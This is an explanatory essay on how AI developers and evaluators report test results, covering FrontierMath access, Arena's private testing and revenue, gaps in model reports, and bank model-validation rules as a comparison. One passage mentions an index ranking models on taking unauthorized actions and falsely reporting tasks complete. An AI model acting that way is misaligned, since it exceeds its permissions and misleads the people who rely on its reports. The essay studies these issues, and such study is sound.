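Access to the problems could also help a company that kept its promise not to train on them. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, each able to solve about a quarter of a 300-problem test. The standard error of each score is 2.5 percentage points, so choosing the version with the best score would raise the result by up to 4 points. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems. The company could also study the problems to decide what kinds of mathematics to emphasize in training. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but such a promise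 wouldn't rule them out.

A set of problems the developer hasn't seen is a good safeguard against all of this. If a model does much better on problems its developer could see than on similar unseen ones, something is wrong. But the unseen set has to be fairly large. With 50 problems and a true success rate of 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a modest advantage from prior access would be hard to distinguish from chance.

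A written agreement and prompt disclosure would have been much easier for Epoch than producing a new set of problems. Disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and readers decide how far to trust OpenAI's score, though it wouldn't have made the test more accurate.

### What the owners needed

Epoch needed money because expert mathematicians are expensive and few organizations would pay them to write problems for AI models. Arena at first mainly needed models, because visitors come partly to try systems unavailable elsewhere, and companies decide who gets those. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public ones, so private testing was a large part of what the site did. Singh and colleagues, who criticize Arena, thought the problems might have built up gradually through concessions to large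 companies, which seems more likely than a plan to favor them.

Arena has since become a business, and some of the companies it ranks are its customers. Felicis, one of its investors, says the leading model developers use the paid evaluation service that Arena launched in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

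These customers can put a test owner in an awkward position without asking for favors, because the owner constantly makes technical choices that move the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on September 30, 2026, the site changed how it scores a model's response to correction. The old score gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time, and Arena noted that this had understated the advantage of the newest leading models. The reasoning looks sound, and Arena published it. But the change helped companies that are likely to be its customers, and an outsider can't easily tell whether Arena would have been as quick to fix an error that favored them.

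Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest, since companies wouldn't pay much for a ranking that nobody believed. That probably helps explain why it publicly rebuked Meta. In October 2026 it also launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures that developers are unlikely to advertise, such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete. But concern for its reputation gives Arena more reason to criticize a single company caught doing something embarrassing than to end private testing, which several of the biggest developers use and most readers of the rankings have never heard of.

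*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and charities pay for continuous testing outside the leading AI companies, using secret questions under strict access controls. It names Epoch AI among the organizations already doing part of this work. With public or charitable money, Epoch would not have needed a secret agreement with OpenAI. Other industries have tried ways of paying evaluators that keep the tested company at a distance. Money would solve only part of Arena's problem, because Arena would still need developers to hand over their unreleased models.

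## What AI developers leave out of their model reports

When a company enters a model on Chatbot Arena, people outside the company do the scoring. In its own model report, the company picks the tests, runs most of them, and decides which results to print and how much to explain. Since 2025, several research teams have reviewed large numbers of these reports to see what they cover and whether a reader could check them. A few have also tested whether the printed scores are right.

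### How much the reports cover

The survey of social topics by Reuel and colleagues, which found that developers reported in much less detail than outsiders, also tracked developers' reports over time. A report got 0 on a topic if it described no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Averaging the quarterly figures by year gives this picture:

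| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The 2022 averages cover only 17 models, and different companies released models in different years, so part of the decline may come from changes in the mix of companies. But Reuel's team also found declines within single companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The decline wasn't steady, since the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

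All these scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a badly designed test could still get a 3. The paper's headline average for developers is 0.77, but the quarterly figures give an average of 0.56 for the 186 reports published at release. The headline average is probably higher because it includes material that developers published later.

The team's interviews suggest some reasons for the pattern. One person at a for-profit developer said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, while another interviewee thought there were no proper tests for it. Offensive and other sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed to companies' fear for their reputations. The prospect of embarrassment can therefore also lead a company to test more. This seems more likely for failures the public would notice anyway, such as offensive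 answers that anyone can screenshot and post, than for things only the company knows, such as how much electricity it used in training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. Much of the fall may not be real, because the team had rewritten the indicators, added companies and gathered the information itself for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so companies evidently have a lot of choice about how much to disclose. No company adequately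 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests.

Developers often leave out safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards and found technical information in over 90% of them, but safety-critical information often in fewer than half. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

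Staufer's team suspected a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies talk about safety in general terms but disclose the evidence selectively. They noted that nine agents had published capability scores. But that is not many more than the five with published safety results, and the other 21 agents had no capability scores either, so many of these companies may publish very little of any kind. Most of the agents also run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish their own safety tests. Those tests don't establish how an agent behaves once another company has given it tools and permissions, and only four agents had a report covering the agent itself.

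### Whether a reader could check the results

A test score is hard to check without the settings used to produce it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and recorded whether each included the minimum details needed to rerun the test. For most tests, these were the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum answer length. They found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one necessary detail.

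The collection included results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the details and developers had supplied 0.0%.

That zero probably exaggerates the difference. The collection draws on leaderboards, volunteer contributions and the output of standard testing software, which can record settings automatically. A developer's score is more likely to come from an announcement, and the settings may be in a long document that nobody copied into the database. The outsiders' 16.6% is also poor. Still, a reader with only the score can't tell how hard the testers tried. Readers can rarely compare two sources, since 98.2% of the pairs in the collection had results from only one party.

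The reports with the most detail about dangerous abilities have gaps too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write of what a report should include about tests of chemical and biological dangers. Two of the researchers usually graded each test separately, then all three settled their disagreements and invited the companies to object.

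The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria were not met by any report, even partly. None of the reports gave a sample question from its tests, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or explained what results would have changed the company's conclusions.

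Two of the paper's examples show how such gaps can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. (The comparison is unfair to the humans on one test, because they had taken a harder version of it.)

The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older o1 model both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. A developer can therefore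 miss a growing danger by using an easier test, without intending to hide anything.

Reed's team picked these examples to illustrate the checklist, so they don't show how often such gaps matter. The team sampled only three reports, from companies that were more open than most, and had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization FAR.AI, found that most companies had not published tests of their models both with and without safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them, and testing with them shows how well they work. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 without its usual refusals, Google tested Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on, OpenAI reported both kinds of test for o1, and DeepSeek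 reported neither for R1. These models are all old now, so the examples are weak evidence of current practice.

The FAR.AI researchers also showed why a report needs results on both knowledge and refusals. They asked four models chemistry questions that were too mild to trigger a refusal, then turned the questions into requests for help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made them look equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. Refusal rates alone would have made o1 and Gemini look about equally safe, although o1 would have been more useful to an attacker who defeated its safeguards. The researchers had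 no access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a substitute for testing those versions directly.

### Whether the published scores are accurate

The published scores may still be correct. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each developer.

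| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

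Epoch also included Mistral Large. Mistral hadn't published its own score for the model, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

All of these differences could be due to chance. Six of the seven favor the developer, but seven coin tosses produce at least six heads or at least six tails one time in eight. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0.

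The comparison could miss a small exaggeration, because Epoch's method would flag a single model only if its developer had overstated the score by roughly 4 to 6 points. The standard errors also seem to come largely from the limited number of questions, and both sides used the same questions, so some of the gaps of a point or two may be real, but gaps that small would hardly mislead a customer. The published numbers on this benchmark are largely accurate, so any serious bias would have to come from which tests developers run and which results they show.

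That conclusion doesn't extend far beyond GPQA. The questions are public and the test is fairly cheap to run, so a company that invented a score for a released model would probably get caught. Nobody outside Anthropic could check a score on the private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in the Claude 4 report. Developers also have less reason to test their models properly for dangerous abilities than on GPQA. Epoch has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, but that matters less here because other people can repeat its tests.

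*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for bias across more tests. Its researchers used a formula that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared nine that at least one of eight large developers had reported with ten that none of them had. Models' estimated ability was slightly higher on the reported benchmarks, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the rate the researchers estimated. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so this one may be due to chance.

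This is reassuring, but the method is coarse, because a benchmark counted as reported if even one company had published one score on it. The method would probably miss a company that published its scores on a benchmark for models that did well and left them out for models that did badly.

*Evaluation Cards*, which seems at first to contradict Epoch, is a good reason not to assume that every benchmark behaves like GPQA, but rather weak evidence that developers inflate their scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. But these include disagreements between outsiders, and the researchers didn't allow for chance or for differences in how people ran the test. The figure also doesn't show whether developers' scores were the higher ones.

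### What a missing result can mean

It is tempting to assume that a missing result is a bad one. Whether that's reasonable depends on how many developers ran the test.

Suppose 1,000 companies each sell one model for inspecting welds, and 300 of the models do badly in dim light. Each company tests its model in dim light, and companies publish 80% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones. Customers then see 560 good results and 60 bad ones. Every published number is correct, but only about 10% of the published results are bad, compared with 30% of all results. Of the 380 companies that publish nothing, 240 (63%) are hiding a bad result.

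Now suppose that only 400 of the companies run the test, and that the share of bad models and the publishing habits stay the same. Then 752 companies publish nothing, but 600 of them never tested. Only 96 of the 752, about 13%, are hiding a bad result. The companies that did test are just as selective as before, but a customer who assumed that a silent company was hiding a bad result would now usually be wrong.

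A survey of published documents can't show how many companies ran the test, or whether they left out a result because it was bad or for one of many more ordinary reasons. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers often drop such tests because they have become too easy, with several leading models scoring above 90 on MMLU. The paper also lists cost and market positioning as possible reasons for a missing score.

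Developers can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Reed and colleagues thought developers might withhold sample questions about biological weapons for fear of helping an attacker, or details of their testing methods because a rival could use them. They suggested that developers show the full details to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. This would give readers better grounds for trusting the result without revealing the sensitive material to them.

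Some companies publish no model report. *Position* (2026), a paper about preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several popular products, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model report. Among the generators that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The researchers warned that companies may have safeguards that their public documents don't describe.

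Developers run tests that outsiders never see. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that for their own decisions they relied on internal testing rather than published benchmarks. This testing included deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, records of how people used it and complaints from users. One of the five thought companies often publicized safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so the five may not be typical. But if relying on internal testing is common, a model report may leave out the evidence the company takes most seriously, perhaps only because results about one product's users are hard to publish in a useful form.

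Comparing a company's reports over time can rule out the possibility that a result is missing because the company had no way to test for it. Meta evidently knew how to test for bias when it released Llama 2, so its later vagueness needs another explanation. The comparison doesn't show whether Meta stopped testing or stopped publishing. Interviews can help identify motives. The remark that companies avoid environmental figures so as not to look bad is fairly direct evidence of one, but it was about companies in general, and nobody in those interviews described a particular score that a company had hidden.

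Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they could find no public information about an agent and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so most of the gaps remained unexplained.

Outsiders can also run the missing test themselves, as SecureBio did with o3. This is the best way to find out whether the missing result would have been bad, but it can't show that the developer knew. None of these studies proves that a particular developer ran a test, disliked the score and withheld it. Proving that would generally take internal records or an employee willing to talk.

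### Comparisons with tobacco, drugs and chemicals

Researchers know much more about concealment in some older industries than in AI, partly because lawsuits exposed internal documents. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI developers may have similar incentives, though the historical cases can't show how often developers act on them. The four practices Ezell and Bucknall drew from those industries are still useful for sorting the surveys' findings.

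The evidence on AI is strongest for influence over research, where interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggested commercial motives. There is also good evidence that companies control who sees their findings, since some tests stay internal, but their reasons are much less clear.

When a company publishes a score without the settings, critics have difficulty challenging it, whether or not the company intended that. It can be just as hard to tell whether a company is refusing to acknowledge a risk or honestly found none. Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and complain that it was too vague. Meta may well have been right, but readers couldn't judge for themselves.

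The comparison with tobacco is limited because the harm from smoking took decades to appear, whereas outsiders can test a released AI model within days, as Epoch did on GPQA. But they are much less able to run tests that require dangerous questions, an unreleased version or a model without its safeguards.

The right remedy for a missing result depends on why it is missing. Among the policies that Ezell and Bucknall consider, whistleblower protections and limits on confidentiality could bring out results that a company already has, but they would do little if nobody has run the test. In that case, the closest remedy on their list is to require the experiments.

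## Bank rules on checking models, from 2011 to the 2026 revision

In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks to look for faults in their own models and to give the job to people who would lose nothing by finding them. Bankers usually call their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC numbered the same text OCC 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017 through its own *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance with a shorter text in which they ask much less of banks.

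The regulators used "model" to mean any quantitative method for turning data into numerical estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. They thought a model could cause harm if it contained errors, or if a bank used a sound model in conditions that didn't suit it. The second could happen without the bank noticing, because markets or customers had changed. A bank would learn of this second danger in advance from out-of-distribution results.

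### Effective challenge

The guidance relied on what the regulators called "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

To shape incentives, the Federal Reserve and OCC relied mainly on independent validation, generally by people who neither developed nor used the model. They also wanted banks to tie validators' pay and performance reviews to how good, critical and unbiased their work was, and to encourage a culture in which staff question decisions. Developers could still do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

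Competence meant knowing both the mathematics and the business that used the model. Influence meant having the authority to challenge developers and take findings higher, and a manager senior enough to make sure the bank acted on them. The regulators suggested looking for influence in a record of models that the bank had changed because of validation. If a validation team can't name any, either the bank's models are very good or the bank is ignoring the team's findings.

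The regulators also warned in the guidance that people who use a model are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them", even though they have a strong interest in a model that works and often notice faults.

This can make a model worse even when everyone is honest. Suppose a credit model has ten errors, five that overstate risk and five that understate it. Loan officers lose business when the model overstates risk, so they report four of those errors but only one of the others. The developers fix all five reported errors. The model now has half as many errors, but four of the five that remain understate risk. The regulators therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

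### A credit model goes through validation

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 small-business loans of $200,000 each. Its lending department builds a model to predict how many borrowers will default in the coming year, using data from 2013 to 2019, when there was no recession. The department's managers earn bonuses for making loans, and a low prediction lets them make more loans.

Under the 2011 guidance, the developers test the model first. They should include "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations" and feed in extreme values to learn where the model stops working. These are stress tests in the sense relevant to AI. When the developers raise the unemployment rate from its usual 5% to 10%, the predicted default rate goes from 2% to 3%. Their data contain no year with 10% unemployment, so nothing in the data contradicts this prediction.

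The bank's validators then take over. The first part of validation is **conceptual soundness**, which means checking whether the design makes sense and whether the data represent the bank's customers and markets. The validators use sensitivity analysis, changing one input slightly to see how the output moves. Each extra point of unemployment adds only 0.2 points to the default rate, which seems too little. One of them builds a challenger model, a second model for the same task, using other lenders' records that go back to 2007. If the bank loses 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, the two models give these results:

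| Conditions | Lending department's model | Challenger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, 5% unemployment | 2.0% default, $16 million lost | 2.1% default, $16.8 million lost |
| Severe recession, 10% unemployment | 3.0% default, $24 million lost | 7.0% default, $56 million lost |

Comparing a model with an alternative is called **benchmarking**. The regulators said a discrepancy should prompt an investigation but doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. The developers could reasonably object that the other lenders had riskier borrowers. The validators can check this by comparing default rates for the years both datasets cover. If the other lenders' rate was only slightly higher in those years, riskier borrowers explain little of the discrepancy.

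The second part of validation, **ongoing monitoring**, begins once a bank starts using a model and also includes benchmarking. Staff check that the inputs are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that the bank's products and customers haven't changed in ways that make the model unsuitable. They also track overrides, cases in which a loan officer ignores the model. If officers overrule it often, or their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. The guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

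The third part, **outcomes analysis**, compares predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. Suppose 207 borrowers default in the first year. The lending department's model predicted 200, and if defaults were independent, chance alone would put the number between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. The model therefore passes, and so does the challenger, which predicted 210.

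The bank could go on like this for years without learning which model is right about a recession. Defaults also tend to cluster, so the range of chance results is wider than 173 to 227, which makes an optimistic model even harder to reject. D'Amour and colleagues found the same difficulty with AI models that score the same on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The regulators warned that in calm periods loss estimates can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect stress. In the example, only the stress test and the challenger reveal the problem before the recession.

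### Who sees the disagreement, and who can stop the model

In a bank that followed the 2011 guidance, several people outside the lending department would learn about the $56 million. The validators would write a report on what they examined, how the model might fail under different economic conditions and whether it needed adjusting, with a summary that non-specialists could follow. Risk-control staff would take the problem and a plan for fixing it to the model's users and senior management. Senior managers would report significant model risks to the board of directors. Internal auditors, who check whether the bank's controls work, would also report to the board. Part of their job was to ask whether the validators had "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies".

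The bank would also keep an inventory of its models, listing each one's purpose, any restrictions on its use, exceptions to policy, validation dates and the people responsible. Bank examiners could read all of this. The regulators asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

Control staff were supposed to have authority to restrict a model's use. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. If the model couldn't be fixed, the bank was to reject it. In the example, control staff might let the lending department use its model to price loans in ordinary years but forbid its use for estimating losses in a recession. They could grant temporary exceptions, with deadlines and limits.

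A bank might prefer to keep the model and add, say, $10 million to its recession estimate as a precaution. The regulators accepted such cautious adjustments but said they were "not an excuse to avoid improving models". The addition would also be far too small if the challenger is right.

Senior managers could still side with the lending department, since they had a large say in what counted as fixing the problem. But a written warning would be on file, and they would have to explain it to an examiner if the recession came.

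### Whether any of the rules require a challenger model

Neither the 2011 guidance nor the 2026 guidance uses the term "challenger model", although people who work in banking often talk as if regulators required such models. The 2011 guidance mentions "benchmark models" and says that validation should include comparison with alternative theories and approaches, which a bank could do without building a second model. The 2026 guidance mentions benchmarking against other models as one option among several.

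In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks for comparisons with "available challenger models" in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), but only "where practicable". A bank that has no challenger can comply without building one. However, the PRA also wants banks to consider how far they have made such comparisons when they rate a model's risk, so skipping them can bring closer scrutiny later. It adds that a retired model can serve as a challenger, which saves the bank from building a new one.

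None of the three documents strictly requires a challenger model, so the validator in the example who built one did more than the minimum.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps effective challenge, the main parts of validation and the model inventory. But it drops or softens most of the passages on people's reasons for avoiding bad results.

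| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators should generally have no role in building or using the model, and no stake in its approval | Critics need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Pay and culture | Reward good, critical validation; encourage questioning | Not mentioned |
| Extreme conditions | Test outside ordinary expectations and at extreme values | Extreme values not mentioned; tests "may include" data from other periods |
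| Users of the model | Rarely question results that favor them | May raise useful questions |
| Stopping a model | Control staff can restrict use; the bank rejects models with faults too severe to fix | Limits on use are one possible control |
| Who learns of problems | Users, senior management and the board | "Relevant stakeholders" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency varies |
| Enforcement | Written as expectations, which examiners often treated as binding | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

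The 2026 guidance changes the rules on independence less than it first appears to. In 2011, the regulators had already written that independence was "not an end in itself" and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Critics could read this as permission to let developers check their own work, but the guidance still asks banks to deal with conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

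The 2026 revision also dropped the passages on pay, which seems more serious. In 2011 the three conditions for effective challenge were incentives, competence and influence. In 2026 they are expertise, independence, and standing and influence. Independence covers only part of what incentives covered, because a validator can work in a separate department under a separate boss and still get a bonus that depends on how much the bank lends.

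The 2026 revision also omits the warning about users. It correctly describes their questions as a source of business insight, but a bank that relied on those questions would still tend to hear about errors that cost it money and miss errors that make it look better.

Under the new guidance, the invented bank could still do everything it did before. It could also skip the test at 10% unemployment and, with some precautions, start using the model before validation was complete because of "an urgent business need". (The old guidance also allowed early use, but its main example was a shortage of data.) The model would then pass its back-tests in ordinary years, and nobody would ever write down the $56 million figure.

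An examiner who noticed that a bank had departed from the guidance could not criticize it for that alone. Supervisory criticism usually means a formal finding of a problem that the bank has to correct. The agencies kept the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But that is a harder case to make, especially before the bank has lost any money.

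The legal change was smaller than it sounds. The sentence about criticism cites regulations from 2021, under which examiners were already not supposed to criticize a bank just for failing to follow guidance. But the law firm Davis Polk says examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law, and it describes the new wording as a deliberate departure from that practice. Some validation duties also never depended on the guidance. The regulators noted in 2011 that the capital rules for banks that used their own models explicitly required validation, and replacing the guidance did not repeal those rules.

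### The agencies' reasons, and their critics

The agencies said they were responding to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modeling. They wanted each bank's checks to suit its size and the risks of its models. They expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Davis Polk, many people had found the old guidance too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places.

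A small bank with a few simple models gains little from validating each of them every year, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the regulator had already told community banks they didn't have to. But the advice on pay and the warning about users added very little to that burden, so the agencies could have reduced it without removing either.

Published criticism of the new guidance has mostly concerned its treatment of AI. The guidance leaves out generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a conventional model that scores loan applications but not to an AI agent that reads the same applications and recommends which to approve. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves what controls such an agent needs.

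American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, particularly with AI agents. In June, Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) accepted that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but argued that banks still have to manage the risks. The agencies had promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, and the American Bankers Association welcomed that plan in the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

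PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. The OCC (2026) has also given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on testing, independent challenge and extensions of model risk management. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in September in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. But he was writing about banks that use AI, and a bank examiner has no authority over the company that developed the model.

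Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue and escalate, out of concern that they would obstruct oversight of AI risks. For unfavorable test results, this complaint seems more important than the missing chapter on generative AI. A bank can apply old principles to a new kind of model, but it has less reason to do so if examiners won't object when it fails to.

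### The British version

The PRA published its principles, known as SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

Each firm must identify a senior executive who is accountable for how it manages model risk. That person must hold a "senior management function", a role that requires regulators' approval and can carry personal penalties. The firm records the duty in the executive's official statement of responsibilities. The duties may include ensuring that effective challenge and independent validation take place, that validators have enough resources, and that the firm fixes problems promptly. In the invented bank, one named person would have to explain why the lending department's model was still in use after the challenger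 had predicted losses more than twice as high.

Independent validation is one of the PRA's five main principles. The PRA expects the validation function to operate separately from a model's developers and owners, to have access to the board, and to have incentives to report limitations. It expects firms that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to show this independence through separate reporting lines. The PRA was still asking for a particular organizational structure while US regulators were moving away from judging validation that way.

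SS1/23 is milder than the 2011 American guidance in some respects. Firms should test models in "plausible scenarios" and find the boundaries within which they work, while the 2011 guidance called for testing with extreme values. When validators find a serious fault, a firm "should consider" restricting the model, whereas the 2011 guidance called for restrictions or rejection. On AI, SS1/23 is broader than either American text. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, and its principles apply regardless of technology, so a bank would struggle to argue that a language model falls outside them just because it writes text.

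The principles were still in force in 2026. In April, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) extended their use. Firms with permission to use their own capital models should now include the models they use to stress-test their capital in their assessments against SS1/23. The same document clarified that meeting the principles is not a condition for getting that permission. A firm that gets permission for the first time has 12 months to comply, so it can start using a capital model before its validation arrangements meet the PRA's expectations, although other rules on capital models still apply.

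### Bad results stayed private

None of these documents calls for a bank to publish an unfavorable validation report. In the example, the validators, managers, directors, auditors and examiners could all know about the $56 million while the bank's depositors and shareholders did not. Separate disclosure rules require some banks to publish comparisons of their predicted and actual trading losses, but those don't include what the validators wrote. US banks generally can't reveal examiners' findings.

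There are reasonable arguments for keeping the reports private. Validators may write more bluntly when they know customers and journalists won't read the result, and a frank report about a bank's loan losses could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The arrangement depends on a supervisor who can read the reports and act on them for everyone else.

The 2011 guidance came closest to requiring disclosure in its advice on buying models. Banks were to get test results from the vendor and a clear explanation of the model's limitations and where using it might be problematic. They were also to expect vendors to keep monitoring their products and to share the results with clients. A hospital with the same expectations would have had good reason to ask Epic how well its model detected sepsis before treatment began. The 2026 text drops the list of what vendors should provide. It recognizes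 that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still calls for banks to understand the model. The change helps AI companies that sell to banks but makes the work of the banks' validators harder.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed similar structures for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), adapting a scheme common in banking. The first line is the people who build and run the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialist risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. In the invented bank, these would be the lending department, the validators and control staff, and the auditors. Schuett argued that AI companies often leave it unclear who is responsible for which risks, and that assigning the roles would expose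 gaps and help directors oversee management.

His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) focuses on the third line. He suggests that auditors independent of senior management could find out whether a company's risk practices work, give the board a more accurate picture, and receive reports from whistleblowers. This could help with unfavorable tests, because an auditor could ask which evaluations the company had planned, which it had run and what happened to the results. The auditor could then tell whether the company had never run a test or had buried the result, which outsiders reading model reports usually can't do.

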